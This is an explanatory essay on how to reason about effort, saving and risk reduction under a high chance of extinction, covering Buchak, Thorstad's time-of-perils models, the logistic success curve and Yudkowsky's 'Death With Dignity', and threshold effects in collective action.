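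A cautious person might square the probabilities. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, a 1% chance of survival is then worth 0.0001 and a 2% chance 0.0004, a gain of 0.0003. Going from 98% to 99% brings a gain of 0.0197, about 66 times as much. Someone like this who expected a catastrophe would have a principled reason to value a one-point cut very little. (Her caution is about how things turn out overall. Disliking the thought that her own effort may make no difference is another attitude, and it can favour different acts.)

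Squaring does not justify the popular preference in Russian roulette, though. If money is still useless to the dead, a person with 100,000 dollars who squares his chances should pay about 80,200 dollars to remove one of four bullets and about 51,800 to remove the only bullet. The amount still depends on the proportion by which removing a bullet raises his weighted chance of survival, which is larger with four bullets. To justify the popular preference, the weighting function would have to rise very steeply just before certainty.

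The main objection to Buchak's theory is that it violates the independence axiom. For example, a patient's illness might develop in any of 100 equally likely ways, and in 98 of them her choice of treatment makes no difference. In the other two, treatment *A* gives her a full recovery in one and death in the other. Treatment *B* lets her survive in both, but in a condition that she values at 0.4, on a scale where death is 0 and a full recovery is 1. If she squares probabilities and would die in all 98 of the other cases, *A* is worth 0.0001 and *B* 0.00016, so she prefers *B*. If she would recover in all 98, *A* is worth about 0.980 and *B* about 0.976, so she prefers *A*. But it is hard to see why what happens in those 98 cases should affect her choice, since neither treatment changes it.

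Buchak answers that a person may reasonably care about the possible results of a choice as a whole, including how good the worst one is, and not only about each result separately. This seems a defensible view of how to take risks with one's own life. It is less clear that people should apply their own attitudes to risk when the lives at stake are mostly other people's.

### When the danger is to everyone

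Extinction would end the lives of people alive now and prevent every later generation, so how much would be lost depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. Thorstad (2022) argues from this in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that pessimism about existential risk weakens the case for reducing it, and he develops the argument in *High risk, low reward*. He disputes the view that reducing these risks is astronomically valuable, far more so than working on problems such as poverty.

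His simplest model, which he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, gives every century of human existence the same value $v$ and the same risk of extinction $r$. The expected value of the future is then

$$v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \dots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}.$$

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

If someone can reduce the risk in this century alone, the value of cutting it by a given fraction does not depend on how high it is. Getting through this century is worth $v/r$, which is the value of the century itself plus the expected value of what follows. Cutting the risk by a fraction $f$ lowers the probability of extinction by $fr$, so it is worth $fr \times v/r$, or $fv$. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even eliminating this century's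 risk is worth only one century.

Reducing the risk by an absolute amount $f$ is worth $fv/r$, where $v$ is the value of a century and $r$ is the risk per century. Pessimism about the risk therefore greatly lowers the value of such a reduction. A cut of a tenth of a percentage point is worth a hundredth as much if the risk is 20% per century as it is if the risk is 0.2%.

The assumption that every century has the same value may be too pessimistic, since later centuries could have more people living better lives. Thorstad therefore lets the value of a century grow in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, or to the square or cube of that number. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth of its size.

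| Growth in value | Risk of 20% per century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Linear | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* | 500*v* |
| Quadratic | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* | 5 million *v* |
| Cubic | 60.5*v* | 73,505*v* | 75 million *v* | 75 billion *v* |

Growth makes any cut in risk more valuable, but far more so for optimists. Lowering the risk in all centuries doesn't solve the problem for pessimists either. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth forever is worth five-ninths of a century, and cutting it by nine-tenths forever is worth 45 centuries.

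### Danger now and danger later

If the risk in later centuries is fixed, reducing this century's risk by a given amount is worth the same whether that risk is high or low. The model can suggest otherwise because it uses the same $r$ for this century and all later ones, so raising $r$ makes humanity's whole future more dangerous. Let $s$ be the risk this century and keep $r$ for the risk in each later century. The future is then worth $(1-s)v/r$, and lowering $s$ by $d$ adds $dv/r$, which does not depend on $s$.

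| Risk this century | Risk in each later century | Value of a one-point cut now | Value of halving the risk now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 10*v* | 10*v* |
| 90% | 0.1% | 10*v* | 450*v* |
| 2% | 20% | 0.05*v* | 0.05*v* |
| 90% | 20% | 0.05*v* | 2.25*v* |

A high risk now makes each percentage point of reduction less valuable only to the extent that it suggests high risk later. Suppose one person thinks extinction is 90% likely this century but that survivors would be fairly safe, while another thinks the risk is 2% this century and will be 20% in every later one. The first should value cutting this century's risk by one percentage point 200 times as highly as the second. How much work that cut would take is a separate question.

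Thorstad thinks that a high risk now is usually a sign of high risk later. People who put existential risk very high mostly do so because new technologies can destroy so much, and future technologies will probably be more powerful still. He argues that for a pessimist to assign astronomical value to reducing the current risk, they must assume that the risk is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. He calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan.

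Suppose the dangerous period lasts $N$ centuries, each with risk $r$, and the risk afterwards is $\ell$ per century. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ is then worth

$$fv\,[1-(1-r)^N] + f r (1-r)^{N-1}\,\frac{v(1-\ell)}{\ell}.$$

The first term covers what people gain during the dangerous period, and it cannot exceed one century's value. Any astronomical value must come from the second term, which covers the safe period. The next table again uses a 20% risk and a cut of a tenth.

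| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6*v* | 16*v* | 160*v* |
| 5 centuries | 0.9*v* | 8.3*v* | 82*v* |
| 10 centuries | 0.4*v* | 2.8*v* | 26.9*v* |
| 20 centuries | 0.1*v* | 0.4*v* | 3.0*v* |
| 50 centuries | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

So the escape works only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has a 64% chance of surviving the weekend and should put considerable effort into improving it. The second is almost certain to die whatever she does about today's risk, and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

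### Will the danger pass?

Thorstad considers several reasons for thinking that the risk will fall and finds none of them convincing. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad objects that neither explains how this would lower the risk so far and so fast. If all nations acted as one, for example, they would consider the interests of all of humanity, but China and India each already contain more than 15% of the world's population, so unity would make extinction less than seven times as important to them as it is now. Thorstad thinks that even a twentyfold increase in importance would fall far short of what the pessimist needs.

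Thorstad takes more seriously an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which consumption creates risk and spending on safety reduces it. As people get richer, further consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they shift resources towards safety and the risk eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the risks pessimists worry about most, such as engineered pandemics and AI, come more from new technology than from consumption. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a device for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. And the model assumes that societies allocate resources optimally, whereas each country would prefer that others pay to prevent extinction.

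Settling other planets would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at one in ten thousand, compared with one in six from all causes. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from an AI that had taken over the Earth.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that some risks don't recur. (Longtermism is the view that the best things people can do now are those that benefit the far future.) Nuclear war threatens humanity for as long as the weapons exist, but the arrival of superintelligent AI may be a transition that people either survive or don't. The paper adds that superintelligence may turn out to be impossible, and that humanity doesn't face this uncertainty anew each century. A benign superintelligence might also suppress the other dangers permanently. Thorstad sets aside the argument that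 AI will end the time of perils as too large for his paper. This leaves a substantial gap, since many pessimists are pessimistic because of AI.

According to the same reply, $r$ should also not be treated as known. A British government review of climate economics assumed a 0.1% risk of extinction per year, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this is at least ten times too high. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01% a year, humanity has about a 31% chance of surviving 5,000 years. Using the average of the two rates gives only 6%. Averaging the rates understates the chance of a long future, because most of that chance comes from the possibility that the risk is low.

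The reply puts the probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. This makes an enormous difference in Thorstad's model. Suppose the later risk has a 95% chance of being 20% per century and a 5% chance of being 0.01%. Surviving this century is then worth about 505 centuries instead of five, and cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth about five centuries instead of a twentieth of one. Thorstad can fairly ask what justifies the 5%, but assuming that the risk will almost certainly stay high needs a justification too. Humans have existed for roughly 3,000 centuries, which would have been practically impossible at a 20% risk per century, so a pessimist already believes that the risk rose recently, and it would not be so strange if it fell again.

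In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) responds to another of Thorstad's papers, which makes a similar point about cumulative risk. The blogger accepts that even at a risk of 0.001% per thousand years, humanity has only about a 0.0045% chance of surviving a billion years, but argues that humanity has some real chance of reaching a state with almost no risk, and that the future could be so large that dividing its value by a hundred or a thousand still leaves far more than any other cause can offer. This is convincing only if the probability given to such a future wasn't just picked to be small but not too small. The 5% version of the argument seems stronger, since it doesn't rely on tiny probabilities of unimaginably large populations.

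The benefit to people alive today is the same however dangerous later centuries are. Gowers's estimate of eight million expected lives saved by a 0.1% cut in risk counts only the present population. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be cheap enough to justify by this benefit alone.

### Several dangers at once

The risk of extinction in later centuries reduces the value of surviving this one, because humanity has to get through all of them. In the same way, each separate danger within a century reduces the value of removing the others. If there are two independent dangers, each with a 50% chance of causing extinction, humanity has a 25% chance of surviving both. Removing one raises that to 50%, a gain of 25 percentage points. With ten such dangers, the chance of survival is about 0.1%, and removing one raises it to about 0.2%, a gain of about 0.1 percentage points.

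Each danger removed doubles the chance of survival, so later removals add more than earlier ones, and the last of the ten adds 50 percentage points. The value of working on one danger therefore depends on whether others will deal with the rest. A measure that reduces all ten dangers can also do much more good than one that removes a single danger completely. Halving every danger, from 50% to 25%, raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 5.6%.

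Someone who gets no value from money after his death would still pay the same to remove one danger, however many others remained, because removing it would double his chance of survival. With the square-root values from the roulette example, he would pay 75,000 of his 100,000 dollars for that 0.1-point increase. A philanthropist who could otherwise spend the money to relieve suffering this year would have no reason to do the same.

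When catastrophes leave survivors, the prospect of one can make averting another more valuable. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, consider disasters that destroy a fraction of what people consume. In a simple example, each of two catastrophes will halve consumption at some future date unless society averts it. If there were only one, society would sacrifice up to 33% of its consumption, now and at that date, to avert it. If a second will happen anyway, it would sacrifice up to 40% to avert the first. The second catastrophe leaves society with less to lose in absolute terms, but it also makes each loss hurt more, and in this example that effect is larger. Another risk of extinction instead makes prevention less valuable, because preventing a nuclear attack achieves nothing lasting if a pandemic kills everyone anyway.

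Society would pay at most 40% of its consumption to avert either catastrophe alone, and at most 60% to avert both. If averting each one costs 35%, society does best to avert only one, even though each is worth averting on its own. After giving up 35% of its consumption, it can less easily spare another 35% of what is left. In the full model, where catastrophes strike at random and more than once, Martin and Pindyck summarize the rule as "benefits add, costs multiply", with both measured in utility. The ordinary rule of averting a catastrophe whenever the benefit of doing so exceeds the cost still works when the projects are few and small, or when utility is the logarithm of consumption.

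Society also can't simply start with the worst catastrophe and work down the list. In another of their examples, society would pay up to half of its consumption to avert the largest of three catastrophes, and up to three-eighths to avert each of the others. Averting the largest would cost a third of consumption, and averting each of the others would cost a fifth. If society could avert only one, it should choose the largest, and averting all three would be better still. But its best policy is to avert only the two smaller ones.

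## Should an agent work less hard when the odds are very bad?

Cutting a 95% risk of catastrophe by one percentage point may be worth as much as cutting a 50% risk by one point, but it takes nearly five times as many hours of work if each hour raises the log odds of success by the same amount. Someone who thinks the odds are very bad would then achieve less with each hour, which might be a reason to work less.

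### The success curve

The success curve gives the probability of success $p$ for each level $x$ of the log odds:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The logistic curve, which converts the log odds of success into a probability $p$, looks like a stretched-out S, steepest in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Its slope is $p(1-p)$, so a small rise in the log odds increases $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times that rise.

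| Chance of success | Slope of the curve | Chance after doubling the odds | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

If a year's work doubles the odds of success from any starting point, it raises the chance of success about 17 times as much when that chance starts at 50% as when it starts at 1%. The gain is similarly small when the chance starts at 99%, so by this reasoning a person who is 99% sure that things will go well has about as much reason to work less as one who is 99% sure that they won't.

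In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 MIRI dialogue, Yudkowsky used this curve to argue for giving up on a project. Amber has invested in a company that wants to build drones, and its head takes no interest in security. She asks Coral, a security expert, to advise him anyway, because raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be so valuable. Coral answers that the odds of failure are more like 1,000,000 to 1, and that very tactful advice might improve them to 200,000 to 1. Both give a chance of success that rounds to 0.0%. She says that if the chance were 15%, it could make a lot of sense to look for ways to raise it to 30% or 80%.

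Coral's advice to the drone company would make success five times as likely. If the chance of success were 15%, multiplying the odds by five would raise it to about 47%, a gain about 80,000 times as large as the one she can offer the company. For Amber to get her 10%, the odds would have to improve more than 100,000-fold.

Coral concludes that people have to triage their efforts and give up on what they can't save. But she also suggests that Amber could try to start another drone company under someone who is good at security. Amber can then abandon her project and still pursue her aim of secure drones. The example is therefore useful for choosing between projects, but it is a poor guide to how hard to work overall when humanity is at risk, because humanity has no substitute.

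### Does an hour of work always add the same log odds?

Nobody has measured how much a year of safety research or campaigning adds to the log odds of success, so it is an assumption that it adds the same amount everywhere on the curve. A simple model supports this assumption. Suppose researchers will succeed if the quality of their work passes some threshold, and the quality they will reach is uncertain and follows a bell-shaped (strictly, logistic) distribution. Work that raises the expected quality by a fixed amount then adds the same log odds wherever the threshold lies. This model seems a fair description of a large joint effort on a problem of unknown difficulty.

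The success curve doesn't describe a raffle well. If there are 1,000 tickets and one prize, each ticket adds a tenth of a percentage point to the buyer's chance of winning, whether she already has none or 500. Someone whose efforts worked like raffle tickets would have no reason to work less hard when her chances were poor. With a combination lock, learning one digit multiplies the chance of guessing the combination by ten, from 0.1% to 1% when three digits are missing and from 10% to 100% when only one is. Work on a lock is least productive at the start, as on the success curve, but it doesn't become less productive near the end.

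The conclusion can even reverse when few people are working on a problem. People usually do the easiest and most useful tasks first, so the first few workers may each accomplish more than the thousandth. Suppose the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are proportional to the number of people working on a problem. One problem has ten people and a 1% chance of being solved, and another has 1,000 people and a 50% chance. An extra person adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of solving the first problem and 0.025 to the chance of solving the second, and so does about four times as much good by joining the smaller group.

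How hard an agent should work depends heavily on why the odds are bad. If a thousand capable people have worked on a problem for years and still have a 1% chance, one more person can expect to add very little. If hardly anyone has tried, the low chance of success is only weak evidence that trying is unproductive.

### Yudkowsky on his own effort

In his "Death With Dignity" post, Yudkowsky puts humanity's chance of survival so low that doubling it would only take it "from 0% to 0%". He proposes, partly for the sake of morale, that people should aim to help humanity die with more dignity, which he measures in log odds of humanity's survival. A project that doubles the odds adds one bit of dignity (the base-2 logarithm of 2), wherever the odds started. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% therefore adds as much dignity as raising it from 50% to 67%.

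Yudkowsky describes matching his own effort to the slope of the curve, though bad odds would be no reason to ease off if dignity were the only measure. He says he fought hardest when survival looked about 50% likely, and he doesn't regret it, though he borrowed against his future and burned himself out to some degree. Now he is taking some time partly off and trying a little less hard, because nobody can fight at full strength all the time and the times when the curve is steeper matter more. He adds that anyone who fights slightly longer still gains slightly more dignity.

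The two positions are compatible if log odds are for comparing projects and the slope is for deciding how much to sacrifice for them. But the slope at 1% is a twenty-fifth of the slope at 50%, and Yudkowsky apparently thinks the chance is well below 1%, so it is unclear why an agent should work only a *little* less hard.

How hard an agent should work depends on what the last hour achieves compared with what else she could do with it, and a very large benefit can fall steeply and still be large. To take an invented figure, suppose an hour of someone's work raises the log odds of avoiding extinction by one part in a billion. With eight billion people alive, that hour saves two lives in expectation at an even chance of success. At a 1% chance she saves one life for every 13 hours, and at 0.1% one for every 125 hours. Most jobs do far less good than that, so even at 0.1% she would have a strong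 reason to keep the job, though less reason to wreck her health for it.

Very bad odds could determine whether someone should do the work at all if her hours have much smaller effects. If each hour improves the odds of success by one part in a trillion, and the chance of success is 1%, she would have to work full-time for more than six years to save one life in expectation. She could probably save several by giving a modest part of her salary to certain charities over the same period.

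*Success without dignity*, a more hopeful essay about the same danger, accepts the curve but argues that we are not stuck at the bottom of it. The essay says the arrival of powerful AI could go many different ways, which is when extra effort is most valuable, and that luck might be enough even without heroic competence. It also warns against burning out. Its disagreement with Yudkowsky about how hard to work is therefore mostly about the forecast, and arguing about stamina or courage won't resolve it.

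### Trading effort between possible situations

*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* gives similar advice for a different reason. Someone who has clear, specific hope and whose methods are making some progress is perhaps in the middle of the curve, and should play less and work more. Someone at the bottom shouldn't give up quite so much of the present. The essay credits Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, with the idea that a person can trade with the versions of herself in other possible worlds. She works harder in the worlds where her efforts matter more, and in exchange spends more time on hobbies in the worlds where her efforts matter less.

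No actual exchange takes place, because the hard-working version gets nothing from the one with the hobbies. The idea makes more sense as a plan a person adopts before finding out which situation she will face. Suppose she thinks that a 1% chance of success and an even chance are equally likely, and that an hour of work does 25 times as much good if the chance is even. She could plan to work 50 hours a week in either case, or 60 hours if the chance is even and 40 if it is 1%. Both plans have the same expected number of hours, but the uneven plan does about 18% more expected good.

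She can shift only a limited amount of work to the hopeful situation. The sixtieth hour of a week is usually more tiring and less productive than the fortieth, and someone who is out of practice may not be able to start working hard on short notice. It is also tempting to decide every time that the current situation is the one for hobbies. The plan does good only if she would recognize the hopeful situation and then work harder in it.

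### Not knowing which situation one is in

Often she can't tell. Suppose she is 90% confident that the situation is grim, with a 0.1% chance of success, and 10% confident that it is hopeful, with an even chance. Her overall chance of success is about 5.1%. A project that doubles the odds in either case adds

$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 16.7 \approx 1.76$$

percentage points to it. About 95% of that gain comes from the hopeful case, which she thinks is probably false.

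If she were certain that the situation was grim, doubling the odds would add only 0.1 percentage points, so a 10% chance that she is wrong makes her work nearly 18 times as valuable. A pessimist who believes the situation is hopeless should therefore think hard about how reliable her judgment is.

On the other hand, if she took her overall 5.1% and read the gain off a single success curve, she would get 4.6 points, which is more than two and a half times too high. A general rule explains the gap. Write $P$ for the overall chance of success and $p$ for the chance in each possible situation. The average slope is then

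$$E[\,p(1-p)\,] = P(1-P) - \mathrm{Var}(p),$$

where $E$ stands for the average over situations and $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ measures how far apart the chances in them are. For a given overall chance of success, the more of her uncertainty is about which situation she is in, the less a small improvement in the log odds will achieve.

In the extreme case, a person thinks that humanity is either certain to survive or certain to perish, and gives survival 5%. On her view, she has no reason to work, because her work can't change the outcome. Another person could also say 5% but think that the outcome is open and depends on skill and luck. She does have a reason to work, because doubling the odds of survival would raise its probability by about 4.5 percentage points.

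This also makes it risky to quote a project's value in bits. In the mixed case, the project is worth one bit in both the grim and the hopeful situations, but less than half a bit overall. It raises the overall chance from 5.1% to 6.8%, which multiplies the odds by 1.37.

### Is the aim to raise log odds or probability?

Now she has a choice between two projects. A broad project doubles the odds in both situations. A narrow one quadruples them if the situation is hopeful and leaves them unchanged if it is grim, perhaps because it improves a method that works only if the problem is fairly easy.

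| | Broad project | Narrow project |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if grim | 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1%, unchanged |
| Chance of success if hopeful | 50% to 67% | 50% to 80% |
| Average gain in log odds | 1 bit | 0.2 bits |
| Gain in overall probability | 1.76 points | 3.0 points |

The broad project improves the average log odds of survival five times as much as the narrow one, but the narrow one increases the probability of survival considerably more.

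Expected utility theory supports the narrow project. If survival is worth 1 and extinction 0, the expected utility of a project is simply the overall probability of survival. A bit of log odds in the grim case is worth a tenth of a percentage point, and no choice of units will make it worth more. (Yudkowsky's log odds would also favour the narrow project if one took them of the *overall* probability, since they always rise when the probability does. The two measures conflict only when someone calculates the log odds in each situation and then averages them.)

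Maximizing average log odds can also give a person a reason to avoid learning something relevant to survival, even if the information is free, as readers of Yudkowsky's post noticed soon after he published it. Suppose one plan has either a 0.1% or a 1% chance of success, with equal probability, and the alternative has a 0.5% chance. The uncertain plan is slightly better, because its overall chance of success is 0.55%. But the average of its two possible log odds equals the log odds of a 0.32% chance. If she were about to learn which figure was right, a person who maximized average log odds would therefore choose the worse plan. If she were never going to learn it, she would treat the uncertain plan as having a 0.55% chance and choose it.

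So log odds shouldn't be the goal, but several people have defended them as a guide for human judgement, much as a person can count her wealth in dollars without valuing each dollar equally.

One advantage of measuring progress by how much it multiplies the odds of success is that people with very different forecasts can agree about it. Suppose researchers make an important discovery. An optimist who had put the risk at 20% now puts it at 10%, and a pessimist who had put it at 99% now puts it at about 98%. The optimist's odds of success have risen from 4 to 9, a factor of 2.25, and the same factor would take the pessimist from 99% to 97.8%. So they roughly agree about the discovery, even though the optimist's estimate moved by many more percentage points, and they disagree about how much of the problem is left. In the same way, two people trying to open a combination lock can agree that finding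 a digit is progress even if one thinks there are three dials and the other thinks there are ten.

This is convenient, but they agree on only part of what they need to decide. Whether to spend another year on the problem depends on the part they still disagree about.

A more ambitious defence appeals to the long run. A gambler who expects to make many more bets shouldn't stake everything she has on a 51% chance of doubling it, even though each such bet raises her average winnings. After ten of these bets, she would have about a 1 in 840 chance of having any money left. She does better to risk a fraction of her money each time, as she would if she were maximizing the logarithm of her wealth. Likewise, someone at the bottom of the success curve may do better to collect improvements that later work can build on than to spend everything on a single attempt to reach safety. She pursues log odds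 in the short run to get the highest probability of success in the long run. Programmers similarly reward a game-playing program for each level it clears, though they only want it to finish the game.

The analogy holds only if later opportunities also multiply the odds and there is a fair chance that they will come. But an agent who is confident that they will come is not at the bottom of the curve. Ten doublings of the odds would take a 0.1% chance of success to about 51%, so if she were confident that all ten would happen, she should already put the chance at about 51%. If she instead thinks there is a 10% chance that other people will supply nine doublings, and that otherwise they will supply none, her own doubling adds about 16.7 percentage points in the first case and 0.1 in the second, or 1.76 points on average. This is the grim-or-hopeful calculation again, and she could have done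 it in probabilities from the start.

Still, few people can directly estimate a change from 0.1% to 0.2%, let alone the chance that nine other projects will succeed. A researcher might be able to estimate whether a project would double the odds. It therefore seems sensible to judge a project's effect in each situation in log odds, then convert the results into probabilities before choosing. People who skip the conversion will spend too much effort on situations in which even a good result leaves almost no chance of success. Those who do convert may instead be tempted to plan only for the situations in which they can win. For that reason, Yudkowsky's post warns at length against picking comfortable assumptions.

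### Saving for a future that may not come

A high risk of catastrophe also affects how to divide things between the present and the future. The simplest model has two periods. A person divides a fixed sum between spending now, $c_1$, and spending later, $c_2$. She has a chance $s$ of being alive in the later period and no use for money if she isn't. If her utility is the logarithm of what she spends, and there is no interest, she maximizes

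$$\ln c_1 + s \ln c_2,$$

and she should save a share $s/(1+s)$ of her money. If she is certain to survive she saves half. With an even chance she saves a third, and with a 10% chance she saves 9%.

Critics sometimes ask people who predict catastrophe whether they are saving for retirement, and suspect those who say yes of insincerity. A common reply is that if the world has a 5% chance of surviving, savings will be useful in that case. This is true, but it doesn't justify saving the normal amount, because money spent now is certain to be useful. At 5%, the optimal amount to save under the model is a little under 5%, rather than half.

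The share she should save depends heavily on how much she minds being poor. If she saves 9%, she will have only a tenth as much to live on later as she has now. If her utility function penalizes poverty more strongly ($-1/c^2$ instead of the logarithm) and she has a 10% chance of survival, she should save 32%.

It also depends on how much of her life would come after the danger. Suppose she has 5 million dollars and expects to live 50 more years barring a catastrophe, but everyone might die in five years. Without the danger, she would spend 100,000 dollars a year.

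| Chance of surviving the danger | Best yearly spending, first 5 years | Best yearly spending afterwards | Benefit of changing plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 182,000 | 91,000 | like having 3% more to spend |
| 10% | 526,000 | 53,000 | like having 77% more to spend |

At a 50% risk, a saver should spend much more in the next five years, but she loses very little by sticking to her ordinary plan. The cost of borrowing, or of withdrawing from a pension early, could easily cancel the benefit of spending more. So a person who thinks catastrophe is as likely as not can consistently save as normal. Someone who puts the risk at 90% within five years and still saves normally needs a better reason, which might be doubt about the date or a job in which people would take her less seriously if she looked reckless.

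*A Slow Guide* applies the same thinking to more than money. It distinguishes harvesting, which is getting value now, from sowing, which is preparing to get value later. Most of the possible value lies in the future, but the essay recommends discounting it somewhat, because the future may not happen and a person who harvests a little will at least have had something. It adds that someone who never enjoys anything now could lose sight of what she wants the future for. A footnote says that this shift towards the present applies particularly to doom that nobody can do anything about, as opposed to doom that will happen unless people act. In the two-period model, $s$ is fixed, so money can only be spent or saved. If some of the money could raise $s$, a high risk might be a reason to donate it instead.

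### Projects that pay off late

Many ways of reducing risk take years, such as training new researchers, building institutions and doing basic research. Whether a pessimist should start them depends on when she expects the danger to come, which she can't work out from the overall probability of catastrophe. Her pension is useless to her unless humanity survives, whereas a slow project is wasted if the danger arrives before it is finished, or if it would have made no difference to the danger. If two people both think extinction is 95% likely, but one expects the decisive moment in two years and the other in forty, only the first should drop ten-year projects because of the date.

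Even a person who thinks the danger will probably come soon may have good reason to work on something slow. Suppose she thinks there is a 75% chance that it will come within ten years, in which case humanity has a 1% chance of surviving. If it comes later, the chance is 20%, because there will be more time to prepare. Overall, she thinks the probability of catastrophe is about 94%. A quick project that doubles the odds of survival only if the danger comes early adds about 0.7 percentage points to the overall chance of survival. A slow project that doubles them only if it comes late adds about 3.3. She should prefer the slow project, even though it will probably be too late, because doubling the odds raises the chance of survival much more when that chance starts at 20% than when it starts at 1%.

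That result depends on the assumption that more time would help. Readers of *A Slow Guide* debated this with its author in 2025. One argued that catastrophe was always the default outcome and that even a fifty-year delay would leave us where we are now. He said that research on making AI more capable gets constant feedback about what works, while research on making it safe gets hardly any, so the gap between them would remain. He also didn't expect institutions to improve in the meantime, arguing that the last meaningful amendment to the American constitution was in 1971 and that political systems have no automatic way of repairing themselves.

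The author disagreed, saying the forecast would be less gloomy with fifty more years. A few capable people founded the United States, and it doesn't seem crazy that a similar group could carry out good plans over a few decades. Another reader accepted that the outlook was poor but thought it extreme to claim that the risk was above 99% and that even fifty extra years couldn't change it.

If the first reader is right, the chance of survival is 1% whether the danger comes early or late, and the slow project in the example adds only about 0.25 points, a third of what the quick one adds. His evidence doesn't quite establish this, because institutions have been getting worse while few people have worked on repairing them, and a serious attempt might go differently. The author's example has a weakness too, since the founders of the United States could see how their institutions performed and amend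 them, but nobody can amend anything after an extinction. The slow project remains the better choice in the example as long as the chance of surviving a late danger is above about 3%, which is a fairly modest requirement.

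## Is a very small chance of making a difference worth acting on?

Suppose one woman faces a 95% risk of extinction and can cut it by five percentage points, while her neighbour faces a 5% risk and can cut it by one ten-millionth of a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, she can save 400 million lives in expectation and he can save eight, even though she is much more pessimistic. Most people who call it futile to work against a catastrophe mean that one person is too small to matter, which is the neighbour's problem. If that were true, it would apply equally to an unlikely catastrophe.

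Eight lives would be a very good result for most people's efforts. But he will almost certainly change nothing, and many people doubt that such a small chance is worth acting on.

### One signature among many

A small influence on a large outcome often consists of a small chance of tipping the balance. Suppose a government will sign a treaty if 500,000 people petition for it, and the treaty would lower the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, which is worth eight million lives in expectation. One signature changes the result only if exactly 499,999 other people sign. If every number of other signatures from 400,000 to 600,000 is equally likely, the chance of that is about 1 in 200,000, so signing saves

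$$\frac{1}{200{,}000} \times 8{,}000{,}000 = 40$$

lives in expectation. The answer depends heavily on what the signer believes about the others.

| Belief about the other signatures | Chance that one more is decisive | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be any number from 400,000 to 600,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 40 |
| 5% likely to be in that range, otherwise far too few | 1 in 4 million | 2 |
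| A million people each sign with a known chance of 50% | about 1 in 1,250 | about 6,400 |
| A million people each sign with a known chance of 49% | about 1 in 10<sup>90</sup> | practically none |

The pessimist in the second row thinks the petition has only a 2.5% chance of success, but signing it still saves two lives in expectation and takes her about a minute. In the last row, the total will almost certainly be within a couple of thousand of 490,000, so there is practically no chance of a near miss. But nobody can predict a real petition's total that precisely, and this uncertainty gives most signers some influence.

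In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit warns against treating very small chances as zero. He imagines nuclear reactors with many components, each of which has a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. An engineer who ignored chances that small would ignore the risk from every component. But 100 reactors with 1,000 components each would run that risk a million times in ten days, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%.

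Parfit thought it equally mistaken to ignore effects because nobody can perceive them. In another of his examples, many wounded men lie thirsty in a desert, and many people can each pour a pint of water into a cart, to be shared equally among the men. Each pint gives each man perhaps one extra drop, which he won't notice. If everyone concludes that her own pint is useless and keeps it, the men get nothing to drink.

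Shelly Kagan applied threshold reasoning to shopping in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). Suppose a butcher orders another 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Then 24 out of 25 purchases don't affect how many chickens farmers kill, and the other one causes 25 deaths. A shopper who doesn't know which purchase is hers should expect to cause one death per chicken, just as if the butcher ordered them one at a time. Kagan thought that cases like the drops of water must have thresholds too, because if no single drop ever made a difference to how a man felt, it is hard to see how all of them together could.

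Mark Budolfson objected in 2019 that real supply chains have slack. Suppose a shop orders 1,000 chickens every week, throws away what it doesn't sell, and will reduce the order only if sales fall below 800. If sales are always between 900 and 950, a customer who stops buying chicken has almost no chance of changing the order, so her expected effect is far smaller than the average effect of a purchase. She is in the same position as the signer in the last row of the table, who knows she is far from the threshold.

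Slack can't make everyone's contribution negligible if the contributions together achieve something. When they are added one at a time, the changes they make must sum to the whole effect. If 500,000 signatures are worth eight million lives, each is worth 16 on average. Someone who thinks her own signature is worth much less needs a reason to believe that it is far from the threshold. She may have one when, for example, nine-tenths of a legislature has publicly promised to vote against a bill. But "I'm only one person" is not such a reason, because it is true of every signer.

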